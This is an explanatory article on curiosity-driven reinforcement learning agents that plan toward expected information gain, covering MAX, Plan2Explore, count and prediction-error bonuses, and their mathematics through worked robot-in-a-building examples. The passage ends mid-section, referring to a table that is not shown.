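# Agents that plan toward expected information gain

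## What does it mean to reward an agent for information?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward usually tracks success at a task, such as points in a game. Since about 1990, some researchers have also rewarded agents for learning about their surroundings, an approach usually called artificial curiosity or intrinsic motivation. They hope that such agents will keep exploring where task rewards are too rare to guide them, and that what they learn will help with tasks nobody has set yet.

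A smaller family of these agents plans its learning. Each one uses a learned model of its environment to predict where it would learn most, and then goes there. The best-known examples are MAX (2019) and Plan2Explore (2020). They plan toward expected information gain, an exact quantity that statisticians had used to compare experiments decades earlier. For a simple case, it can be calculated by hand.

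### A robot in an unfamiliar building

Suppose a robot starts in the lobby of an unfamiliar office building. At each step, the robot is in some *state*, such as the room it occupies and which doors are open. It takes an *action*, such as driving north or pushing a door, then reaches a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a number. The robot doesn't know the probabilities of reaching each new state, such as how likely a push is to open a given door.

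A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most formulations give less weight to later rewards, using a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

If the building's owner gives the robot a point for every parcel it delivers, the reward is extrinsic. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes for itself. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes it as belonging to the agent's own learning algorithm, but the agent can optimise it in the same way as an extrinsic reward. According to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, the main approach is to use a weighted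 sum of the two. Either weight can be zero, so a robot with no parcels to deliver can still maximise its intrinsic reward. The reward for a parcel stays at one point however many the robot has delivered, whereas a reward for learning shrinks as the robot learns and reaches zero once it knows the building perfectly.

To compute such a reward, the robot needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of what the environment will do next, given the current state and an action. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, studied an agent in a similar building, a maze of 36 rooms. The agent has four unreliable moves, does not know which move goes in which direction, and sometimes hits a stretch of wall that sends it back to a base room. They measured the agent's ignorance in bits, as the distance between its predictions and the true probabilities.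 They also stressed that, because the agent has a body, the most informative place may be several rooms away, and the agent has to coordinate a series of moves to get there.

### What trying a door is worth

The robot comes to a storeroom door. It has two candidate world models. In the first, staff leave the door unlocked, and a push opens it with probability 0.9. In the second, they keep it locked, and a push opens it with probability 0.1. The robot has no reason yet to prefer either model, so it gives each a probability of one half. Those two probabilities are its *beliefs*.

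Now it pushes, and the door opens. Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, moves the beliefs from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The *information gain* of that observation is the divergence between the beliefs after it and the beliefs before it:

$$\mathrm{IG}(o)=\sum_m p(m\mid o)\,\log_2\frac{p(m\mid o)}{p(m)}$$

Here $m$ ranges over the candidate models and $o$ is the robot's observation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged, and it grows as they shift further. For the open door it is 0.531 bits. If the door had stayed shut, the beliefs would have shifted equally far the other way, and the divergence would also have been 0.531 bits.

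*Expected information gain* is the average of this quantity over the observations the robot might make, weighted by how likely the robot currently thinks each one is. Both outcomes here give 0.531, so the average is also 0.531.

There is another way to get the number, and it is the one that practical systems use. Bayes' rule implies that $p(m\mid o)/p(m)$ equals $p(o\mid m)/p(o)$. Put the second ratio in place of the first inside the logarithm, average over outcomes, and split the logarithm of the ratio into a difference. What remains is

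$$\mathrm{EIG}=H\Big(\sum_m p(m)\,p(o\mid m)\Big)-\sum_m p(m)\,H\big(p(o\mid m)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469. In words, expected information gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of each model's own prediction. For the storeroom the averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each model alone has an entropy of 0.469. The difference is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

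The second formula uses only the agent's current beliefs, so the agent can calculate the value of a transition without making it. While still at the other end of the corridor, the robot can work out the value of trying the storeroom door. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019), the paper that introduced MAX, builds on this property.

### The lift and the storeroom

Further along there is a lift. When the robot presses the button, the door opens at once if people have left the lift on that floor, which happens about half the time. Both of the robot's models assign a probability of 0.5 to the door opening at once.

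| | Storeroom door | Lift door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening, first model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of opening, second model | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the models' predictions | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction gives 50/50 odds for both doors, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. But pressing the lift button has no information value, because neither outcome favours one model over the other and the agent's beliefs do not change.

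The two doors illustrate the two standard kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data would remove, such as the models' disagreement about the storeroom. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes, such as the lift's comings and goings. The storeroom has both kinds, because even a robot that knew the right model would mispredict that door one time in ten. The 0.469 bits in the table measure this aleatoric part. The epistemic part shrinks as the robot learns. Once the door has opened, the robot expects it to open again with probability 0.82, and the same calculation gives a second push a value of only about 0.21 bits.

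A single predictor, however good, is therefore not enough to find what is worth learning. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that even if a sequence model makes the best possible predictions, no reward computed from finitely many of those predictions along the agent's path matches information gain in every environment. The agent needs some representation of the alternatives it is choosing between. MAX and Plan2Explore get one by training several models on the same experience and measuring how much their predictions differ, which is known as ensemble disagreement.

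The phrase "uncertainty that more data would remove" needs a qualification, because it matters which data the agent collects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that closely matches the robot's building. Suppose the robot spends a month pressing the lift button and collects thousands of observations. Its uncertainty about the storeroom stays at 0.531 bits, because the lift carries no information about which model is right. Pushing the storeroom door shrinks that uncertainty geometrically. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends partly on what data the agent can collect, and distinguishes a third kind, which the agent can remove only by changing where its data come from. This gives a robot that can drive a good reason to collect data elsewhere.

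Expected information gain is also calculated from the robot's beliefs, which may leave something out. Suppose the lift follows a timetable, but neither candidate model includes the time of day. The sum is still zero, although there is plenty to learn. In the statistics of choosing which data to collect, the same difference of entropies is called BALD. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that BALD only estimates how much uncertainty will go away in the long run, and that the error can be large.

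### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

Researchers have rewarded curiosity in several other ways, but they use terms inconsistently. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out that many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, though the two are very different. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) classifies 18 definitions of surprise.

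*Novelty* measures how rarely the agent has visited a state. In the simplest version, the reward is one divided by the square root of the number of visits, so a robot entering a room for the hundredth time gets a tenth of the reward it got the first time. Novelty doesn't depend on the agent's predictions. As *Novelty is not surprise* explains, a rare state can still be exactly what the world model predicted.

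*Surprise*, or prediction error, measures how badly the world model predicted what happened. A common formula is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Both of the robot's doors score 1 bit whatever happens, and the lift will always score 1 bit. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) give the similar example of a die, which stays surprising however often the agent has watched someone roll it. This happens because, as Elmoznino and colleagues show, surprise is on average the sum of information gain and aleatoric entropy, which is 0.531 + 0.469 bits for the storeroom and 0 + 1 for the lift. An agent that seeks the total can therefore keep returning to noise that it can learn nothing from.

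*Learning progress* is how much better the model predicts an observation after learning from it than it did before. When the storeroom door opens, the prediction for that event rises from 0.5 to 0.82, an improvement of 0.71 bits. The lift yields no improvement, so learning progress also ignores noise. It differs from information gain, which measures a change in beliefs rather than predictions and was 0.53 bits for the same event. Many authors call information gain "Bayesian surprise".

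### From experiments to curious machines

The idea of measuring how much can be learned from an observation is older than reinforcement learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's new theory of information to compare experiments, starting from what the experimenter already believes about the unknown quantity. Part of the paper concerns the design of experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", which is also the aim of an agent rewarded only for information.

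Jürgen Schmidhuber, then working in Munich, took the step from choosing experiments to building curious agents. His own later history, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, describes a 1990 design with two neural networks. One predicted what the agent would sense next. The other controlled the agent and used the predictor to search for behaviour that would bring the most reward, part of which was proportional to the predictor's errors. The controller would seek out whatever the predictor predicted badly. As the predictor improved there, that part of the reward would disappear, and the controller would grow "bored" and move on.

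Noise breaks this cycle because the model never gets better at predicting it. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identified this fault and instead rewarded the agent for *changes* in the reliability of its predictions. Schmidhuber tested the scheme in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random, because the agent discovered which states it could still learn from and concentrated on them. Schmidhuber later illustrated the idea with a room of red and blue boxes, where every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds white noise. An agent rewarded for improvement only has to learn to open the next red box, including ones it has never seen.

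*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) then made information gain itself the reward. The agent counted how often each action in each state had led to each outcome, and used the counts to estimate probabilities. After every step, it received a reward for how much those estimates had just changed. The paper tested three measures of change: one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the change in entropy, and the sum of the changes in probability. The last two were simpler and worked best. The agent learned a policy from these rewards through Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running score for every action in every state.

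Their small test world had ten states. In nine of them, every action had a fixed result. In the tenth, every action led to a state picked at random, so learning the odds took many visits. The only way into the tenth state was one particular action from the ninth. The information-seeking agent eventually learned to take the quickest route to the tenth state from anywhere. After 262,144 steps, its estimates were about three times closer to the truth than those of an agent acting at random (a total divergence of 0.35 against 1.07). In a larger world with 100 states, it learned as much in 26 million steps as random exploration did in 1.6 billion.

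At first, however, the curious agent did far worse than random exploration. After 1,024 steps in the small world, its error was about 68, compared with 3 for random exploration. Storck and colleagues attributed the delay to the time Q-learning needs to settle on a strategy. The agent was rewarded only for changes in its existing estimates, so it had no incentive to seek out the tenth state until it had entered that state by chance and its estimates had changed.

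## How does planning toward novelty differ from a bonus for novelty already met?

Most curious agents built since Storck's earn a reward only for something they have already met. Shyam and colleagues call this behaviour *reactive exploration*, in which the agent finds something new by accident and only then starts learning more there. In *active exploration*, the agent predicts where novelty lies and plans a route to it.

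### A reward after the event

A reactive agent repeats one loop. It acts on its current policy and stores what happened. A scoring program gives each stored step a novelty score, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to any task reward the step earned. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the policy toward the steps with the highest totals. Finally, the scoring program trains on the new experience, so the same step will usually score lower next time. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) describes such a loop and notes that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to update the policy. Reactive methods differ mainly in how they calculate the novelty score.

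Counting visits works in a building with a few dozen rooms. In a video game hardly any screen appears twice, so the count is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is. They compare the probability it gives a screen before and after training on that screen once more. If the figure barely moves, the model has already met many screens like it. Solving for the number of visits gives a *pseudo-count*,

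$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the two probabilities. A rise from 0.10 to 0.11, for instance, gives a pseudo-count of about 9. The bonus is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. With it, an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with such rare rewards that most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

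Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for surprise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict features of the next video frame from the current frame and the agent's action. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and those of the frame that arrives. A second network learns these features by using the frames before and after an action to predict which action the agent took. Leaves moving in a breeze don't help with that prediction, so the features tend to omit them. With no other reward, the agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

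Random network distillation (RND) computes a novelty bonus without predicting what happens next. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) pass each observation through a neural network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the output, and its error is the bonus. The error is high for unfamiliar observations. Because the fixed network always returns the same output for the same input, the bonus for watching a coin toss fades once both faces are familiar, even though the result stays unpredictable. Without any task reward, the agent consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. However, the bonus has no clear unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate at which it fades with repeated visits can't be known in advance, since it depends on how the network trains.

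*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to the planners, because it rewards information gain itself. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which holds a probability distribution over its weights rather than single values. That distribution represents the robot's beliefs about the storeroom. After each step, the program estimates how far the new observation would shift the distribution and adds this divergence to the reward. *VIME* also defines the expected gain along a whole trajectory, and describes reinforcement learning as a way "to approximate planning" for it. But the agent has to take the action and see the result before it can compute anything. At the storeroom door, a robot using VIME would receive its 0.531 bits after pushing, but would have had no figure for the door beforehand.

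This calculation is also slow. Achiam and Sastry found that VIME took 6 minutes 21 seconds for 15 rounds of training, while a plain surprise bonus that performed about as well on the hardest task took 3 minutes 23 seconds.

### Over-commitment

Suppose a robot receives a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a room. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.33 on the ninth. Suppose also that the robot's policy values each room at the average bonus it has received there so far. After nine visits to one room, that average is 0.52, although the tenth visit will bring only 0.32. The room next door, which the robot has never entered, has yielded no bonus and so is valued at zero, although its first visit would bring 1. The robot therefore returns to the old room. Each return lowers the average a little, so the robot spends real steps unlearning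 a preference that was out of date from the second visit.

Shyam and colleagues call this *over-commitment*. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes the same problem in agents that learn values. The bonus persists in their estimates after it has run out, and they may oscillate between neighbouring states. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), who introduced Plan2Explore in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, object that a curious agent of Pathak's kind measures a state's novelty only after reaching it, and is then drawn back to a state that is no longer new.

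A bonus can also run out too soon. An agent may use up the reward around the edge of the territory it knows without taking the few actions that lead beyond it, a failure called "detachment" that *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* discusses. Achiam and Sastry saw a similar failure when they rewarded an agent for learning progress in a simple task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The agent's model of the car stopped improving early, so the reward fell to exactly zero and the agent did poorly.

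### Scoring a step before taking it

An agent can calculate expected information gain before it acts, so Shyam and colleagues build a second environment from the agent's own world model. It has the same states and actions as the real one, but the reward for each step is the expected information gain. The agent fits its models to all its experience so far, generates imagined rollouts, and scores each step. It then trains a policy on those steps or searches among them for a good sequence of actions. It acts in the real environment only after this planning, then updates its models with the result.

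Suppose a robot is in the lobby, three moves from the storeroom door, which it has never touched. A reactive robot has received no bonus for that door, so it has no incentive to go there. An active robot calculates that pushing the door on its fourth action would yield 0.531 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 0.39 bits from the lobby, so the robot heads for the door unless another option scores higher. Once the door has opened, the robot values a second push at 0.21 bits. If it then makes a new plan, no past bonus distorts its choice.

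In Storck's small world, too, models with no data on the one action that led to the tenth state would probably disagree about that action, which would give a planner a reason to try it.

However, planning brings back a small version of the original fault. MAX scores every step of a plan using the beliefs the agent holds at the start. It therefore scores a plan to push the storeroom door twice at 1.06 bits, when the agent should expect only 0.74. Shyam and colleagues report that, as a result, the agent in one of their test environments, a chain of 50 states, planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones.

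### How sharp is the line?

A reactive agent can take account of distant novelty if it has already met that novelty or something very like it. Most of the methods above train a value function, an estimate of all the reward to come, which carries novelty backwards along the route that led to it. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, a robotics paper by Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), describes a reactive agent as one that follows immediate curiosity and disregards the long-term effects of its actions, which doesn't fit most of these methods. Storck's agent, after its first accidental visit to the tenth state, learned the quickest way there from anywhere. Burda and colleagues let the stream of novelty rewards run on past "game over" so that it would cover everything new the agent might find later. With no task reward,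 their agent found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. At 0.999, a bonus 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value, compared with 5% at 0.99. When they added the game's own score, the higher discount factor for novelty hurt exploration.

An agent with a novelty bonus can even prefer the unknown. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups novelty bonuses with "optimistic initialisation", in which the agent initially assumes that every untried action will bring a high reward. If the robot valued every unvisited room at 1 instead of 0, it would go next door straight away. But optimism alone can't distinguish the storeroom from the lift, since both doors are equally untried.

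Over-commitment doesn't separate the two kinds of agent either, because it can be fixed without planning. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) trains two policies side by side and periodically resets whichever has earned less reward. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) feeds the statistics behind the bonus, such as visit counts, into the policy, which can then learn that a much-visited room gives only a small bonus. The simplest fix is to recompute old bonuses with the latest model. All nine of the robot's stored visits would then have the current low score, and the average would drop at once.

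Shyam and colleagues compared MAX with a reactive agent in simulated robot tasks. They gave both agents the same models and the same score, and regularly retrained the reactive agent's policy from scratch on freshly scored experience. This makes the comparison a fair test of planning, but it doesn't measure how much over-commitment hurts a reactive agent. MAX differed only in having a second phase of training on imagined steps alone, which they call "the key feature distinguishing active from reactive exploration".

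Plan2Explore's rewards also go stale. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that its reward keeps changing as the models learn, and its exploration policy carries over from one round to the next. But the policy can unlearn outdated behavior by training on imagined trajectories, which takes computation, while a reactive agent that does not rescore its experience has to unlearn it by taking more steps in the real environment.

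### The score and the place of learning

Whether an agent is active therefore depends little on which novelty score it uses. A count bonus can belong to a planner. Bellemare and colleagues describe an algorithm of 2008 by Strehl and Littman, called MBIE-EB, which computes the value of a state $x$ as

$$V(x)=\max_a\Big[\hat R(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(x')\big]+\beta\,N(x,a)^{-1/2}\Big]$$

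Here $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the agent's current estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $N$ is the visit count and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent uses its learned model to work out how to reach actions it has rarely tried.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on fruit-fly behaviour, uses MAX's disagreement score as an ordinary reward for steps already taken. Having a world model does not by itself make an agent plan toward novelty. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a system for driverless vehicles, has a world model, but its curiosity bonus compares the model's estimate of the situation before and after an observation, so it can be calculated only after the observation.

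Two recent papers distinguish planning toward novelty from rewarding novelty already met in slightly different ways. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast VIME, which computes a one-step information gain inside a learner that does not plan, with MAX and Plan2Explore, which use information gain inside a planner with a longer horizon. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran 24 intrinsic rewards, including Pathak's curiosity, RND and MAX's disagreement, in a single agent whose exploration policy trains on imagined rollouts, so even RND is a way of planning toward novelty in that agent. The two descriptions are consistent if we treat what the score measures and where the policy learns as separate questions.

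| Score | Policy learns from steps taken | Policy learns through the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Bellemare and colleagues | MBIE-EB |
| Prediction error | Pathak and colleagues | Keller and colleagues |
| Random network error | Burda and colleagues | Keller and colleagues |
| Disagreement between models | *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* | Shyam and colleagues; Sekar and colleagues |

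Kim and colleagues draw a further distinction within the right-hand column. They want exploration to be "online" as well as "imaginary", meaning that the robot replans at every step, because a real robot soon drifts from any trajectory planned in advance.

Better planning does not make up for a poorly chosen score. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent begins with an irrevocable choice. It can *inspect*, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, or it can *play*, which keeps the display producing random digits and colours. They prove that for any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ skips the inspection, because the random display keeps the counts more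 even. A policy that maximises expected information gain inspects at every finite horizon. Bellemare and colleagues had argued that a bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is at least as exploratory as one for information gain, since it is never smaller. The two results are compatible because the information in Bellemare's theorem concerns how often each observation occurs, whereas in the alarm example it concerns which world the agent is in.

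### What a planner cannot imagine

A planner can only seek novelty that its model can represent. Keller and colleagues found a related limit in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and craft tools. After exploration, they froze the world model and trained policies for the game's own tasks inside it for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates. Up to 50,000 updates, more imagined practice improved the agent's score before any real practice at the task. Training for 500,000 updates brought no further gain and left the agent worse at improving through real experience. In a simulated walking task, however, more imagined practice helped throughout. Keller and colleagues suggest that the Craftax model may predict familiar situations well but represent the steps needed for further progress poorly, so that extra training commits the policy more firmly to what the model already covers.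 The result bears on exploration only indirectly because these were task policies, but Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy in the same way.

Disagreement between models gives some protection because it shows where the agent's data are thin. But it cannot reveal something that every model leaves out, such as the lift's timetable, and planning further ahead does not help.

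## How do MAX and Plan2Explore work?

MAX and Plan2Explore both plan in imagined rollouts, with ensemble disagreement as the reward. MAX takes short lists of numbers as input, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, whereas Plan2Explore takes camera images.

### MAX: several networks in place of beliefs

Shyam and colleagues use a small set of neural networks in place of explicit beliefs. Each network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and trains on a different subset of the stored transitions. Where there is enough data to learn what happens next, the networks should make similar predictions. Elsewhere, a network's prediction depends on which transitions it trained on and on its random starting weights, so the predictions tend to differ. In the smallest test environment, the chain of 50 states, three networks trained on the same data, and their different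 starting weights were enough to make their predictions differ.

In the storeroom example, Bayes' rule shifted probability from one model to the other when the door opened. MAX instead always weights its networks equally and retrains each one on the new transition, which moves their predictions toward what happened.

MAX plans in an internal environment that Shyam and colleagues call the exploration MDP, short for "Markov decision process", the standard name for a reinforcement learning problem. Planning starts from the agent's current real state. For each imagined step, MAX picks one of the $N$ networks at random and samples the next state from its prediction. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of all $N$ predictions, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. This is the same calculation as for the storeroom door, with the $N$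 networks as the only candidate models, all equally probable. The reward cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, which is 1.58 bits for three networks and 5 bits for 32.

The program draws a new network at every step, so one imagined rollout can mix hypotheses. For example, the storeroom door might open on the first push and stay shut on the second, although either network alone would usually predict the same result both times.

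### Searching inside the models

In the chain, the agent can move left or right, but in about half the states the "right" action moves it left. Here MAX plans online, meaning it searches each time it has to choose an action. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its simulations on the branches that look best. At every real step, the program runs 25 rounds of search and simulates five random continuations each time it extends the tree. The agent then takes the action with the highest average score, trains the networks on the new transition, and discards the tree because its scores came from the old networks.

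A search tree cannot include every action of a simulated four-legged robot, because each joint can receive any force within a range. For such robots, Shyam and colleagues train a policy on imagined data. Every 25 real steps, they retrain all 32 of their networks from scratch and then train a new exploration policy. They train the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that keeps a policy's actions varied while it learns. The policy trains first on the stored real transitions and then on 50 rounds of 50-step imagined rollouts from the current state, so training uses at least 100 imagined steps for each real one.

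### Disagreement between continuous predictions

When a state consists of real numbers, each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for every number. Averaging the networks' predictions gives a mixture of Gaussians. The Shannon entropy of a mixture has no exact formula, because it contains the logarithm of a sum, which does not simplify. Shyam and colleagues therefore replace Shannon entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy:

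$$H_2(p)=-\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$$

Squaring a sum of Gaussians gives a sum of products of pairs, and the integral of each product is known exactly. With this entropy, the same difference as before becomes the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

$$-\ln\Big[\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{|\Omega_{ij}|^{1/2}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\Delta_{ij}^{\top}\Omega_{ij}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}\Big)\Big]-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\ln|\Sigma_i|}{2}-c$$

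Here $\Sigma_i$ is the variance that network $i$ predicts (a matrix when it predicts several numbers), $\Omega_{ij}$ is the sum of the variances of networks $i$ and $j$, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between their means, and $c$ is a constant. The first term grows as the predictions overlap less. The second term subtracts the average width of the individual predictions.

If two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation, the divergence between their predictions depends only on how many standard deviations separate their means. It is 0 bits if the means coincide, 0.55 bits if they are two standard deviations apart, and close to 1 bit if they are far apart.

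The predicted variances cause a further difficulty. In an environment with no randomness, the true variance is zero, and the networks predict variances that are tiny but not equal. The agent could waste effort on resolving these differences. In a noisy environment, however, ignoring the variances could lead to poor exploration. Shyam and colleagues rescale each variance with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

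$$\hat\Sigma_i=\Sigma_U-\lambda(\Sigma_U-\Sigma_i)$$

$\Sigma_U$ is an upper limit on the variances. The score uses the variances as learned at $\lambda=1$, while at $\lambda=0$ every network gets the same variance and only the means matter. Shyam and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all their continuous environments, so their score depends mostly on how far apart the predicted means are, and Plan2Explore's reward depends only on that.

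### Plan2Explore: imagined rollouts without images

Plan2Explore takes images of 64 by 64 pixels as input. An encoder network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers. A recurrent world model then combines the embedding with its memory of earlier images and actions into a compact *latent state*. The memory is necessary because a single image of a leg does not show how fast the leg is moving.

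The world model estimates each latent state in two ways, once with the new image and once from the previous latent state and action alone. Training brings the two estimates closer together and fits a decoder network that reconstructs the image from the latent state. After training, the model can use the second estimate alone to predict many steps ahead without generating images.

This world model is a single network, so it provides no disagreement. Sekar and colleagues add five small predictors, each with two hidden layers. Every predictor takes the latent state and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image. The five differ in their starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

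$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $K$ is 5, $\mu_k$ is the prediction of predictor $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. Sekar and colleagues multiply the result by 10,000, which improved performance in some environments. They also tried predicting parts of the latent state, but the embedding worked better, possibly because it gives the predictors more to model. *InDRiVE* (2025), which applies the same method to simulated driving, predicts part of the latent state instead.

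Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy with Dreamer, an earlier method for learning behaviour inside a world model. The program encodes stored images as starting states and rolls the world model forward from each one. An *actor* network chooses the actions, and a *critic* network estimates how much disagreement will follow each latent state. Every step of the imagined rollout is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in an action would change later rewards and adjust the actor to increase those rewards.

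MAX uses its ensemble both to generate the imagined steps and to score them, whereas Plan2Explore generates the steps with its world model and uses the five predictors only to score them. Plan2Explore also does not search when it has to act, because its actor has already learned from planning and returns an action immediately.

The agent begins with a few random episodes. It then trains the world model, the five predictors, the actor, and the critic, runs the actor in the real environment, adds the new episodes to its data, and trains again.

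### From information gain to a variance

Sekar and colleagues start from the same difference of entropies, where $h'$ is the next embedding and $w$ stands for the unknown best parameters for a predictor:

$$I(h';w\mid s,a)=H(h'\mid s,a)-H(h'\mid w,s,a)$$

Getting from this formula to the variance takes three approximations.

*A few models represent all of the agent's beliefs.* The program gives each of the five predictors a probability of one fifth and everything else a probability of zero. The agent can therefore learn only which of the five networks is right, although probably none of them is. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIG* that learning this provides at most $\log M$ of information for $M$ models. For five models, that is 2.32 bits, and a single observation can provide all of it.

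Each predictor outputs only a mean, and the derivation assumes that the noise around it has the same variance everywhere. The second entropy is then constant, so the agent can maximise information gain by maximising the first entropy alone.

Training by squared error pulls all five predictions toward the average outcome. They eventually agree even about a random event, so the agent does not seek out noise. This matters when noise varies from place to place. In a simple prediction problem, Caron and colleagues found that the total entropy of the prediction peaked in the noisiest region, even though the models had plenty of data there, but expected information gain stayed low.

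But a fixed variance overvalues noisy observations. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about an average outcome has a variance of 4. If these beliefs are Gaussian, an observation with noise variance $\sigma^2$ is worth $\tfrac12\log_2(1+4/\sigma^2)$ bits. That is 1.16 bits when $\sigma^2$ is 1 and only 0.16 bits when it is 16, because one noisy reading reveals little about the average. Plan2Explore gives both observations the same reward.

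The remaining entropy is again that of a mixture of Gaussians, the obstacle that led Shyam and colleagues to the Rényi formula. Sekar and colleagues argue that this entropy is greatest when the predicted means are far apart, so they reward the variance of the means instead. Unlike the entropy, the variance has no upper limit.

As in MAX, the reward also scores each imagined step separately, with beliefs fixed at the start of the rollout.

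### Replacing novelty with a task

When exploration ends, the experimenter supplies a reward function for a task, such as a simulated cheetah's running speed. The program uses it to label the stored data with rewards, and trains a small network to predict the reward from the latent state. It keeps the world model and trains a new actor and critic in imagined rollouts, using the predicted reward instead of disagreement. It no longer uses the five predictors or the exploration policy.

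In the *zero-shot* version, the agent attempts the task without further practice in the real environment. In the *few-shot* version, it collects 100 to 150 episodes of the task and adds them to its data.

The exchange is possible because a model of how the cheetah's body moves does not depend on the task, so the same world model can serve for running forward, running backward and flipping over. The model does depend on what the agent has explored, though. If a task gives a reward in only one rare situation and the agent never reached it, every reward label is zero and the reward predictor can't learn what earns the reward.

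### A worked example

Suppose the robot in the office building has never used the ramp to the loading bay. Three networks predict that it will roll 2, 3 and 7 metres if it drives onto the ramp. The average is 4, so the predictions differ from it by −2, −1 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, and dividing by $K-1=2$ gives a variance of 7.

On the familiar corridor carpet, the networks predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The variance there is 0.01, so the planner chooses the ramp. The robot drives onto it and rolls 3.2 metres. After retraining, the networks predict 3.0, 3.2 and 3.7 metres. The average is 3.3, the squared differences from it add up to 0.26, and the variance is 0.13.

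The table also gives the Jensen–Rényi divergence that MAX would use, on the assumption that every network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

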